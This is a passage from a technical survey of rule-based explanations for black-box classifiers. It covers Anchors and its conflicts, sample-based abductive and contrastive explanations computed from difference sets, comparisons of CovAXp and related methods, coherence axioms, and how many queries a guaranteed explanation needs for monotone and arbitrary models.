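The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts Anchors among the widely used baselines. Recent studies have tested some of the assumptions Ribeiro and colleagues made in 2018, including that conflicts between anchors are possible but unlikely. Two anchors conflict if they predict different classes and some input meets the conditions of both.

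Siala and colleagues repeated the original experiments on the same three datasets, with four kinds of model for each. They computed anchors for all the validation instances, then used a solver to check whether any input satisfied both anchors in each pair with different predictions. They found such conflicts in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, affecting 0.25% to 9.4% of the pairs. For boosted trees on the income data, 565 anchors produced 3,195 conflicting pairs. The longest anchor in each combination had between 12 and 17 conditions.

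The model can give the shared input only one class, so each conflict proves, without another query, that at least one of the two rules has a counterexample. But the shared input may be unrealistic, because the solver excluded only contradictory values of a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. Ribeiro and colleagues had also expected fewer overlaps among a small, deliberately varied selection of anchors, but the 2025 experiment did not test this.

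Siala and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to have fewer conflicts, but the loan data are an exception. Logistic regression had the most conflicts there (9.4%), although its accuracy on new cases was within 0.1 percentage points of the most accurate model's.

The time needed to find an anchor depends heavily on how long the model takes to answer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured averages of 0.2 to 8.5 seconds per explanation for models that predict income, and 61 seconds for an image classifier. One explanation took 513 seconds for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters that judged whether comments were positive or negative.

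Their remedy is to store unfinished rules and reuse them. When a new input resembles an earlier one, the method takes the earlier input's unfinished rule, replaces each feature with the most similar one in the new input, and adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. For Llama 3, this cut the time to 59 seconds and the number of queries by 87%. The average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, and coverage fell from 10% to 9%. However, Yu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.6, which by the formula above means only 40% confidence that a rule reaches 95% precision.

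*ReasonX* compares Anchors with rules taken from a decision tree fitted to the black box. Over 100 instances, raising the minimum precision made the Anchors rules longer and applicable to fewer inputs. The tree's rules were longer on average than those from Anchors, but they were more precise and had greater coverage. They were also ten to a hundred times faster to compute, because the tree is fixed, while Anchors starts a new search for each instance.

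### A different rule on the next run

In the repeated runs of LORE and Anchors described earlier, Guidotti and colleagues measured the overlap between rules with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two rules share by the number that appear in either. For neural networks, the averages were:

| Data | LORE | Anchors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Reoffending risk (COMPAS) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
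| Income | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The rules can all be correct even when the score is low. The lender's two abductive explanations are both correct, but they share one feature out of three, which gives an index of 0.33. Someone who sees only one run cannot tell whether another run would give a second correct rule or contradict the first. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the choice of rule then depends on the seed.

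Reusing old rules, as Yu and colleagues do, adds another source of variation, because the rule for an instance can depend on which inputs the user explained earlier. A larger record of queries helps if the search makes full use of it. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of queries, the solver's rules became more precise as the record grew, while the precision of the rules from Anchors fluctuated.

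### What a high precision does not rule out

A rule can be precise without explaining anything about the instance. If a lender refuses 96% of applicants, a rule with no conditions that always predicts refusal has 96% precision and full coverage. By the definition of an anchor, it is the best explanation of every refusal, although it mentions none of the applicant's features. Comparing a rule's precision with the frequency of the class it predicts would reveal the problem.

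The confidence level also applies to each rule separately, so an auditor who collects 500 anchors at 95% confidence has to allow for around 25 whose true precision is below the threshold. As before, each estimate holds only for the distribution that supplied the queries.

A rule can match the model on every sampled input and still have counterexamples. With 50 yes/no features, a rule with two conditions covers $2^{48}$ inputs, or about 281 trillion. If the model gives the opposite answer for one in a thousand of them, 59 random queries would find no counterexample 94% of the time. Anchors could then accept the rule with an estimated precision of 100%, even though it would be false for about 281 billion inputs.

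## Logical explanations computed from a recorded sample

A sample-based explanation has to fit every recorded answer, however many features that takes. Cooper and Amgoud defined the abductive version, and Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez added the contrastive version. By contrast, Anchors accepts a rule that is wrong for up to 5% of the inputs it covers, and the solver of Koriche and colleagues returns a rule with some errors if no short rule fits every recorded answer.

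The definitions are the same as for the whole model, except that only recorded inputs count. A set of features is sufficient on the sample if every recorded input that agrees with the instance on it has the same class. Changing a set of features can alter the class if some recorded input of another class differs from the instance only in those features. An explanation is a minimal set of either kind. Létoffé and colleagues describe such explanations as a rigorous alternative to those from Anchors. The explanations follow rigorously from the recorded answers, but they may not hold for inputs that nobody submitted.

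### Difference sets

To compute these explanations, one compares the instance with each recorded input of another class. The features on which the two differ form that input's difference set.

Suppose a refused application differs from an approved one only in features D and E. Changing D and E in the approved application to the refused one's values would overturn the approval, so {D, E} contains a contrastive explanation. Any explanation of the approval must fix at least one of D and E, because otherwise the refused application would meet its conditions too.

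A sufficient set therefore needs at least one feature from every difference set. This is also enough, because no recorded input of another class can then match the instance on the whole set. So the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with every difference set, which computer scientists call minimal hitting sets.

The duality also holds in the other direction. If a set $Y$ shares a feature with every abductive explanation, then the features outside $Y$ cannot contain a whole abductive explanation, so fixing all of them is not sufficient to guarantee the class. Some recorded input of another class must then agree with the instance on all the features outside $Y$, so its difference set lies inside $Y$. The minimal such sets $Y$ are the minimal difference sets, which are the contrastive explanations.

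Finding contrastive explanations for a whole model requires a search, but for a sample they can be read directly from the table of recorded inputs. There are at most as many as there are recorded inputs of other classes.

### Nine recorded queries

*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) works through an example with a sample of nine inputs, each described by five yes/no features. The input to be explained is row 9.

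| Row | A | B | C | D | E | Class | Difference set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {D, E} |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | {A} |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | {C} |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | {A, E} |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | {B, D} |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | {B, D, E} |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none (same class) |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none (same class) |
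| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none (the instance) |

Rows 4 and 6 add no contrastive explanations, because each of their difference sets contains a smaller one. The contrastive explanations are {A}, {C}, {D, E} and {B, D}. An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each of these sets, so it needs A and C, plus either D or both B and E. The abductive explanations are therefore {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, E}.

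Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues also trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the nine rows and used Anchors to explain row 9. With a sampling size of 100, Anchors returned the rule "A, B and E are all 1". Row 3 meets all three conditions, but the forest puts it in class 0. The rule fails because it includes nothing from the difference set {C}.

The nine rows leave 23 of the 32 possible inputs unqueried, but some conclusions hold whatever the classifier returns for those inputs. Row 2 differs from the instance only in A and has the other class, so no set without A can be sufficient. Row 3 proves the same for C. Whenever a difference set contains a single feature, that feature is necessary for the model's decision.

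The sample does not prove that {A, C, D} is sufficient, because {A, C, D} also applies to the inputs (1,0,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1,0), which are not in the table. Querying the classifier on these two inputs would settle the matter here, but with dozens of features there would be far too many inputs to check.

### One explanation, the shortest one, or all of them

Marques-Silva and his co-authors give a fast algorithm for finding one abductive explanation, which the later paper calls FastAXp. It starts with every feature in the explanation and tries removing them one at a time. For each difference set, it keeps a count of how many of the set's features are still in the explanation. If removing a feature brings any count to zero, the algorithm puts the feature back and restores the counts.

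In the nine-row example, alphabetical order produces these counts after each trial release:

| Feature tried | {A} | {C} | {D, E} | {B, D} | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | keep |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | release |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | keep |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | keep |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | release |

The result is {A, C, D}. If the algorithm tries D before B and E, it releases D and ends with {A, B, C, E}, the result that Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues report. The order of the features determines which explanation the user sees, as it does in the solver-based procedure for known models.

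With $m$ features and $n$ recorded inputs, the algorithm by Marques-Silva and his co-authors takes time of order $mn$. They regard it as optimal because building the table of differences alone takes time of order $mn$. Cooper and Amgoud's procedure goes through the whole record again for every feature, so it takes time of order $m^2n$ (their paper swaps the two letters). For 1,000 features and 10,000 inputs, that is roughly ten billion steps instead of ten million.

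Finding the abductive explanation with the fewest features is NP-hard. The proof uses the set-cover problem, which is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Each item becomes a row, each available set becomes a feature, and a row's difference set contains the features whose sets include that item. A method that always found the shortest explanation quickly would therefore also solve set cover quickly. The shortest contrastive explanation is easier to find because it is the smallest difference set.

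There may be too many abductive explanations to list in practice. Suppose a sample has 40 features and 20 inputs of the other class. The first input differs from the instance only in features 1 and 2, the second only in features 3 and 4, and so on up to features 39 and 40. An abductive explanation needs exactly one feature from each pair, so there are $2^{20}$ of them, just over a million. A user who only wants to know which features are relevant on the sample does not need this list, because the relevant features are those that occur in at least one contrastive explanation.

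These worst cases hardly appeared in the experiments of Marques-Silva and his co-authors. They used 30 datasets with 10 to 250 features and between 1,000 and over a million rows, and explained the classes recorded in the data instead of querying a model. Starting from the list of contrastive explanations, finding one abductive explanation took at most 71 seconds, finding the shortest took at most 67, and finding 10,000 took at most 139. Building the complete list of contrastive explanations took more than 250 seconds for seven datasets, and almost nine hours for one of them, because the algorithm compares every difference set with every other. FastAXp can skip this step and work from the unfiltered difference sets.

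The mathematics is older than its use for explaining models. Fields such as rough sets, the logical analysis of data and testor theory have long studied which columns of a table are enough to tell its classes apart. In testor theory, a minimal set of such columns is called a "testor", and Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues adapted their method from an algorithm for finding testors.

### Five methods on 35 datasets

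Their method, CovAXp, is designed to find short explanations without a full search. It starts with no features and scores each one by adding the number of difference sets that contain it to the share of same-class inputs that agree with the instance on it. It then adds features in order of score, counting only the difference sets that contain none of the features chosen so far. It rejects a feature that is in none of these remaining sets, or one that would make an earlier choice unnecessary. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another feature.

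In the nine-row example, E has the highest score. CovAXp adds E and then D, but it also needs A to exclude row 2, and A would make E unnecessary. So it goes back to E alone and ends with {A, B, C, E}. Every minimal explanation that contains E has four features, so starting with E rules out the shorter explanation.

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues compared CovAXp with FastAXp, Anchors and two other methods. One, which they call MinAXp, finds a shortest explanation. Cynthia Rudin and Yaron Shaposhnik devised it, and the experiment used a version that passes the problem to a logic solver. The other, GreedyCF, comes from *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022). The original version uses the duality to turn the results of an existing counterfactual explanation system into a rule, but the version in the comparison worked from the difference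 sets. It takes a few unmet sets at a time and adds the smallest group of features that meets them all. It does not remove features that later become unnecessary, so starting from B in the nine-row example, it returns {A, B, C, D}, although {A, C, D} is sufficient.

The test used 35 datasets with 5 to 1,617 features. For each dataset, Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues trained a random forest and explained its decisions on ten instances, using up to 10,000 training rows as the sample. The comparison covers 322 of the 350 instances, because Anchors or GreedyCF ran out of time or memory on the rest.

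| | Anchors | GreedyCF | MinAXp | FastAXp | CovAXp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of features | 4.16 | 4.54 | 2.36 | 3.44 | 2.48 |
| Largest number of features | 54 | 33 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Average time (seconds) | 62.0 | 19.6 | 1.36 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Longest time (seconds) | 600 | 600 | 216 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Recorded inputs of other classes excluded | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
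| Recorded inputs of the same class covered | 26% | 8% | 10% | 5% | 13% |

CovAXp's explanations were on average 5% longer than the shortest possible, and exceeded that length in only 36 of the 350 cases. CovAXp was also the fastest method, but MinAXp took only 1.36 seconds on average, so a user with a few decisions to explain could usually wait for a shortest explanation.

Four of the methods build their rules to exclude every recorded input of another class, and they are scored on that same sample, so their 100% scores were guaranteed in advance. Anchors drew its own queries, so its 96% measures how well its rules did on inputs they had not been fitted to. A fair comparison would test all five methods on new queries, which the experiment did not do.

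Low coverage is another limitation. CovAXp's rules applied to 13% of the recorded inputs with the same class as the instance, half the share that Anchors' rules covered. Most decisions for a class would therefore need a different rule.

Koriche and colleagues object to abductive explanations because even the shortest may have too many conditions for a person to follow. The sample-based explanations in this test were short, but using a sample can shorten explanations regardless of how simple the model is. A set of conditions that is sufficient for the whole model is also sufficient on any sample, so the shortest sample-based explanation is never longer than the shortest one for the whole model. It may be shorter only because the sample lacks the inputs that would have required another condition.

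CovAXp can also stop early, once its rule excludes a chosen share of the inputs of other classes. With that share set to 96%, the average for Anchors, its rules were shorter than those from Anchors on 30 of 34 datasets. The rule's precision can be much lower than this share. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 recorded applicants were approved, and a rule for approval covers 130 of them (13%). If the rule excludes 96% of the 9,000 refused applicants, it still covers the other 360, so its precision is only 27% (130 of 490).

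Numerical features also need care. If an applicant's income is 31,417 and no other recorded applicant has exactly that income, every difference set contains income, and "income is 31,417" becomes a sufficient explanation on its own. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues avoided this by dividing the values into ranges before comparing them. If the ranges are too wide, however, a refused applicant might fall into the same range as an approved one on every feature. The difference set is then empty, and no explanation of the approval exists.

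### What another query can change

Marques-Silva and his co-authors give an example with four yes/no features, where the instance (1,1,1,1) has class 1. The first sample contains that instance and six other inputs.

| Input | Class | Difference set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0,0,0) | 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| (0,0,1,0) | 0 | {1, 2, 4} |
| (0,0,1,1) | 0 | {1, 2} |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0 | {1, 4} |
| (1,0,0,0) | 1 | |
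| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | |

The contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 4}, so the abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 4}. The other nine possible inputs are then added to the sample. One of these, (1,0,1,1), has class 0 and differs from the instance only in feature 2, so feature 1 is no longer sufficient and {1, 2} replaces {1}. The explanation {2, 4} is unchanged. This input alone causes the change. Since the sample now contains all 16 inputs, {1, 2} and {2, 4} are the true abductive explanations.

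A decision tree fitted to the first sample split only on feature 1, so its only abductive explanation was {1}. The sample-based method also gave {1}, which was wrong, but it offered the correct explanation, {2, 4}, as an alternative. The first sample was not enough to tell which of the two was correct.

New queries cannot refute a contrastive explanation, because it rests on a recorded input that has another class, so changing the features it lists can always alter the decision. More queries can at most show that some of those features were unnecessary, as happened when {2} replaced {1, 2}. Marques-Silva and his co-authors call contrastive explanations pessimistic because they assume nothing about unseen inputs. Abductive explanations are optimistic. They assume that no unseen input is a counterexample, so a new query can refute them.

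Adding features does not always repair a refuted explanation. Suppose the lender's form records star signs, which the model ignores. By chance, none of the refused applicants in the sample shares the approved applicant's star sign, so star sign alone is an abductive explanation on the sample. A query with the same star sign and no income would refute it. No true explanation contains star sign, so adding features to this one can only produce a rule with a useless condition.

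Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues did not measure how stable the explanations are, partly because one can predict which new queries would change an explanation. Measuring how often explanations change would still require recomputing them after adding more queries.

Other algorithms can have the same instability. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) prove that any method meeting three conditions must sometimes withdraw an explanation when the sample grows. The method explains every recorded instance by some of that instance's feature values, agrees with the sample, and includes no feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary.

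### Explanations that contradict each other

Sample-based explanations of opposite decisions can both apply to a third input, as with the mouse, the eagle and the platypus. In the auditor's first four queries, the lender approved (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) and refused (0,1,1) and (0,0,1), where the features are income, collateral and guarantor. On this sample, "has an income" explains the approval of (1,1,1), and "has no collateral" explains the refusal of (0,0,1). Someone with an income and no collateral meets both conditions, so one explanation implies approval and the other implies refusal.

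Both explanations agree with the sample, because no recorded applicant has this combination. But as with conflicting anchors, at least one must be false of the model. Here both are false, since the lender refuses (1,0,0) and approves (1,0,1).

Here the auditor could avoid the conflict by choosing "has no income" as the explanation of the refusal. Amgoud and colleagues show that there is not always such a choice. Their proof uses three inputs with two features:

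| Input | Class | Only minimal explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0,1) | 0 | the second feature is 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | the first feature is 1 |
| (0,0) | 2 | both features are 0 |

The input (1,1) meets the conditions of the first two explanations, and neither (0,1) nor (1,0) has another minimal explanation. The same problem can occur with only two classes if there are three features. Suppose (1,1,1) and (0,1,0) have class 1, while (0,1,1) and (0,0,0) have class 0. The only minimal explanation of (1,1,1) is that the first feature is 1, and the only minimal explanation of (0,0,0) is that the second feature is 0. The input (1,0,0) meets both conditions.

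Amgoud and colleagues state the result as a conflict between formal requirements, or axioms, for a method that builds explanations from the instance's own feature values:

- Success means that every instance in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility means that no explanation contains a feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary.
- Coherence means that explanations of different classes never apply to the same input.

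No method can guarantee all of these properties for every sample. FastAXp, CovAXp and MinAXp do not guarantee coherence. Some earlier methods do not guarantee success, so they leave certain decisions unexplained. Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility, which means accepting explanations with unnecessary conditions. They would keep success because legislators increasingly recognise a right to an explanation, and coherence because an explanation should not be wrong.

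The simplest coherent method explains each decision by the entire instance, which is useless. A better method, the irrefutable explainer, keeps only explanations that do not conflict with any valid explanation of another class. On the lender's four queries, "has an income" fails this test because it conflicts with "has no collateral". The shortest irrefutable explanation of the approval of (1,1,1) is "has an income and has collateral", which happens to be true of the model. For the refusal of (0,0,1), it is "has no income and has a guarantor". The lack of income is sufficient by itself, and the guarantor is included only because "has no guarantor" was a valid explanation of the approval of (1,1,0).

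Such extra conditions can make an explanation very long. Amgoud and colleagues used a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. "Gives milk" is a minimal explanation for classifying the antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is one for classifying the crow as a bird. These explanations conflict because an animal could in principle have both properties, though none in the dataset does. One irrefutable explanation for the antelope needs 14 features, including that it has a tail and is not venomous. Removing any one of the 14 would allow a conflict.

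The other proposal keeps the explanations short. It fits a decision tree that reproduces every recorded answer, which is always possible, and then explains that tree. The tree assigns each input exactly one class, so its sufficient explanations cannot contradict each other. For the zoo data, the antelope's explanation is again "gives milk", and the crow's becomes "gives no milk and has feathers".

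Coherent explanations can be false of the black box. A tree can reproduce the lender's answers to all four queries by splitting on income alone. Its explanations are then "has an income" for every approval and "has no income" for every refusal. These never conflict, but the first is false of the lender, which refuses (1,0,0). An irrefutable explanation can also be false. "Has an income" would have been irrefutable if the auditor had recorded only the approval of (1,1,1) and the refusal of (0,1,1).

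## How many queries a guaranteed explanation needs

If an explanation has to hold for the whole model, not just a recorded sample, the auditor must also rule out counterexamples among the unqueried inputs. How many queries this takes depends on what the auditor already knows about the model.

### One hidden exception

Suppose a lender's form has 30 yes/no features, and the model has approved every application the auditor has submitted. The model may approve all 1.07 billion possible applications, in which case the empty set of features is sufficient for approval. Or it may refuse exactly one, and then a sufficient explanation of an approval has to include a feature on which the approved applicant differs from the refused one.

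These two models give identical answers until the auditor submits the exception. If the exception is equally likely to be any input, a million queries have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Choosing the queries carefully does not help, because each approval rules out only the application just submitted. To be certain that a rule with five conditions has no counterexample, the auditor would have to query all $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) inputs it covers. A guarantee from fewer queries requires an assumption about the model.

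### Two queries per test for a monotone model

The most useful assumption is that the model is monotone, like the original lender's, meaning that raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for explaining any monotone black box whose features each have a lowest and a highest possible value.

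To test whether a set of features is sufficient, the method keeps those features at the instance's values and makes two queries, one with all the remaining features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. Every input that agrees with the instance on the set lies between these two inputs, so its class lies between theirs. If both get the same class, the set is sufficient. Otherwise, at least one of them is a counterexample.

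Their example is a model that turns four marks between 0 and 10 into a grade. The score is the larger of $0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H$ and $R$, where $Q$ is the quiz, $X$ the exam, $H$ the homework and $R$ an optional research project. A score of 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E. A student with the marks (10,10,5,0) gets an A. The method tries to release the marks one at a time:

| Mark tried | Lowest completion | Highest completion | Outcome |
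| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz | (0,10,5,0): C | (10,10,5,0): A | keep |
| Exam | (10,0,5,0): E | (10,10,5,0): A | keep |
| Homework | (10,10,0,0): A | (10,10,10,0): A | release |
| Project | (10,10,0,0): A | (10,10,10,10): A | release |

The abductive explanation is that the quiz and exam marks are both 10. Finding it took eight queries, or $2n$ for $n$ features, and the explanation holds even if marks can be any real number in the range. To find a contrastive explanation, the method starts with every feature released and fixes them one at a time, which also takes two queries per feature.

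A feature such as income has no natural upper limit, so the auditor has to choose one. The guarantee then covers only incomes up to that limit.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchors on two small datasets. Their method, which guarantees that an explanation has no counterexamples, needed 24 queries per explanation on one dataset and 16 on the other. Anchors, which relies on estimates and gives no such guarantee, needed 1,217 and 2,967. The explanations were about equally long, but the rules from Anchors had counterexamples for 64% of the instances in one dataset and 19% in the other.

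Listing every explanation is harder. Even deciding whether the number of abductive explanations for an instance exceeds half the number of features is NP-complete. In the experiments, though, using a solver to propose untested sets added almost nothing to the running time.

The auditor also has to know that the model is monotone. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) notes that this is generally difficult to decide for Bayesian network classifiers, even with the model in hand. With queries, a single pair of answers can show that a model is not monotone, but confirming that it is may require trying nearly every input, because an exception could be hidden among the untried ones. An outsider would usually have to rely on the model's developer or a legal requirement for this information, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that source.

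### Fewer queries than features

Two queries per feature are manageable for a loan form but not for a model with a million features. Theorists have asked whether a short explanation can be found with fewer queries than there are features. They call a sufficient set a certificate and measure a model with $n$ yes/no features by its certificate complexity $C$. Each input has a smallest certificate, and $C$ is the size of the largest of these. For the original lender, $C$ is 2. The smallest certificate for every approval has two features, the refusal of (1,0,0) needs both "no collateral" and "no guarantor", and every other refusal needs only "no income".

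The certification problem is to find a certificate with at most $C$ features for a given input. If the model is monotone, any certificate from which no feature can be dropped has at most $C$ features. Suppose we have such a certificate for an approval and set every feature outside it to 0. The model still approves this new input, which has some certificate of at most $C$ features. Because the model is monotone, the features at 1 in this second certificate are sufficient by themselves. They all belong to the original certificate, and no feature can be dropped from the original, so they make up all of it. The original therefore has at most $C$ features.

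An older method by Dana Angluin uses this fact. It starts with all the features that favour the decision and tries dropping them one at a time, which takes at most $n$ queries. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Query Complexity of Certification* that no method can do much better if each query differs in only one feature from an earlier one. Suppose a model with 1,000 features simply copies one of them, and the instance has every feature at 1. Finding that feature by changing one at a time may take hundreds of queries. Setting half the features to 0 at once shows which half contains it, and repeating this on the remaining features finds it within ten queries.

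Blanc and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $C^8 \log n$ queries. It starts with an empty set and adds influential features, rather than trimming a large set. If each feature is 1 with the same probability $p$, a monotone model's approval rate rises from 0 to 1 as $p$ does. The algorithm finds the value of $p$ at which the model approves half of all inputs, which is about 0.6 for the lender. At this value, changing income would alter 84% of decisions, compared with 24% for either collateral or the guarantor.

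The algorithm fixes the most influential feature at 0 if $p$ is at least one half, and at 1 otherwise. With income at 0, the lender refuses everyone, so "no income" is a certificate for some refusals. But the instance (1,1,1) has an income, so the algorithm sets income to 1 and repeats the process on the remaining model, which approves anyone with collateral or a guarantor. This model approves half of its inputs when $p$ is about 0.29, so the algorithm fixes collateral at 1, and the model then approves everyone. The certificate for (1,1,1) is income and collateral.

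With more features, one round may have to fix many of them before the model becomes constant. Blanc and colleagues show that each step moves the halfway value of $p$ by at least a constant divided by $C^3$, so a round takes on the order of $C^3$ steps. Any certificate for approval shares a feature with any certificate for refusal, since otherwise one input could satisfy both. Each round therefore shortens the remaining certificates for one of the two classes, so at most $2C$ rounds are needed. Angluin's method then reduces the result to at most $C$ features.

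They also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $C \log n$ queries. Suppose a model approves an applicant exactly when a particular set of $C$ features are all 1. There are $\binom{n}{C}$ such models, and each has a different certificate for the applicant whose features are all 1. Since $q$ yes/no answers can distinguish at most $2^q$ cases, an algorithm needs about 78 queries when there are 1,000 features and $C$ is 10.

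Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, closed the gap with a much simpler algorithm. To explain an approval, it lists the features that equal 1 in the instance and sets all the others to 0. Because the model is monotone, a binary search can then find the shortest initial part of the list that is still enough for approval, using about $\log_2 n$ queries. The last feature in that part is indispensable, so the algorithm keeps it. It then searches the features before it in the same way, and stops when the kept features are enough by themselves.

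For the lender's list of income, collateral and guarantor, income alone fails but income and collateral together succeed, so the algorithm keeps collateral. Collateral alone is not enough, so the algorithm adds income and stops. It keeps at most $C$ features, so it makes at most $C(\log_2 n + 1)$ queries. For a refusal, 0 and 1 swap roles.

This guarantee does not extend to the shortest certificate for a particular input. Gupta and Manoj construct a monotone model that rejects any input with fewer than $k$ ones, approves any input with more than $k$, and approves only one secret combination of exactly $k$ ones. For the input with every feature at 1, any $k+1$ features form a certificate, but the only certificate with $k$ features is the secret combination. With 30 features and $k = 15$, a 50% chance of finding it can require about 78 million queries, and finding it shortens the explanation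 by only one feature.

### Without monotonicity

Kelly and Chockler call monotonicity the most important assumption behind computing logic-based explanations. Their claim is too strong for models one can inspect, since explanations of decision trees can be computed without assuming monotonicity. The claim is much closer to the truth for black boxes, some of which, such as image classifiers, are not monotone.

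Blanc and colleagues prove that an arbitrary model can require on the order of $2^C$ queries. Their proof uses a larger version of the hidden exception, a model that approves only applicants with particular values on $C$ secret features. Each query has a $2^{-C}$ chance of describing such an applicant. Until one does, the model refuses every applicant, and the auditor learns almost nothing about which features matter.

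Conversely, a small $C$ means that exceptions cannot be too rare. If the model is not constant, each class contains at least a fraction $2^{-C}$ of all inputs, because some certificate with at most $C$ features guarantees that class. The same holds among the inputs that meet any given set of conditions. Enough random queries will therefore refute every false certificate. The table gives rough numbers for $n = 1{,}000$ and $C = 10$.

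| Setting | Order of growth | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotone, minimum for any algorithm | $C \log n$ | 78 |
| Monotone, Gupta and Manoj | $C \log n$ | 110 |
| Monotone, Angluin | $n$ | 1,000 |
| Monotone, Blanc and colleagues | $C^8 \log n$ | a billion, ignoring constants |
| Any model, random queries, 95% confidence | $2^C\, C \log n$ | 58,000 |

At this size, Blanc and colleagues' algorithm is far worse than Angluin's, so its value was theoretical. The number of queries for arbitrary models rises from 58,000 to over 100 million if $C$ is 20. Even with 58,000 queries, the auditor has to know an upper limit on $C$ and check all of the about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of ten features against the answers.

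Being able to choose queries matters as much as monotonicity. An auditor who has only uniformly random inputs and their classes may need on the order of $2^C$ such examples, even if the model is monotone. A recorded dataset therefore gives much weaker guarantees than an interface that accepts invented applications.

Access to the model itself removes only some of these difficulties. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) note in *Certification with an NP oracle* that without monotonicity, a certificate can have on the order of $n$ features, none of which can be dropped, even when $C$ is only of order $\log n$. A method that removes one feature at a time can get stuck at such a certificate. Their algorithm uses a logic solver to find certificates with on the order of $C^5$ features. Finding a certificate close to the shortest one for a particular input would remain hard even if every call to the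 solver were instant.

### When no explanation exists

If every input has the same list of features, an abductive explanation always exists, because the whole instance is sufficient. Methods for texts and molecules, which vary in size, usually present part of the input as the explanation. Such a part is sufficient if every input containing it gets the same class.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that an input may have no sufficient explanation, meaning no part that guarantees its class. For example, the review "great" is positive, but it is also part of the negative review "not great", so even the whole review is not a sufficient explanation. They prove that every input has a sufficient explanation exactly when no input is part of another with a different class. Whether this condition holds depends on what counts as a part. In graphs,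 a path of three nodes is part of a triangle if edges can be deleted, but not if only whole nodes can be.

They checked ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and reviews, and found such conflicts in nine. In a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules were part of a molecule with the opposite label. A classifier that reproduces these labels cannot have a sufficient explanation for every input, and more queries would not help. In a dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of the inputs were part of an input with a different label, but removing all the conflicts would have required relabelling 82% of the dataset.

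### High probability instead of certainty

A guaranteed explanation can also be too long to use. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a model with 1,000 yes/no features. The first feature is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one, and an applicant needs 1,250 points for approval. For an applicant with every feature at 1, an abductive explanation needs the first feature and 250 others. But fixing only the first feature at 1 leads to approval with a probability above 99.9999% if all the others are set by coin toss.

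A probabilistic abductive explanation is therefore a set of the instance's feature values that, used as the conditions of a rule, has a precision of at least $\delta$. For one fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent queries that estimate the precision to within $t$, with confidence $1-\gamma$:

$$M \geq \frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 queries, however many features the model has. An error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445. (The 59 answers that can satisfy Anchors must all match, whereas Hoeffding's bound covers any mixture of answers.)

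The auditor must choose the rule before making these queries. Suppose a search tests 1,000 rules that all have a precision of 90%, with 59 queries for each. About two of them will match on every query by luck, and the search will rank those two highest. To get all 1,000 estimates within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula requires 2,120 queries per rule, or over two million in total. Searching first and then testing only the winning rule on 738 new queries takes far fewer. If that rule fails, testing the runner-up in the same way creates another chance for a rule to pass by luck, so the confidence level has to account for each attempt.

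Finding a good rule is a separate problem, because adding a condition that the applicant meets can lower the rule's precision. The original lender refuses (1,0,0). If we set each feature by a fair coin toss, a rule with no conditions predicts refusal with 62.5% precision. Adding the applicant's income to the rule lowers the precision to 25%, because most people with an income get the loan. A set of conditions can therefore fail the precision threshold even though a smaller set inside it passes, which cannot happen with ordinary abductive explanations.

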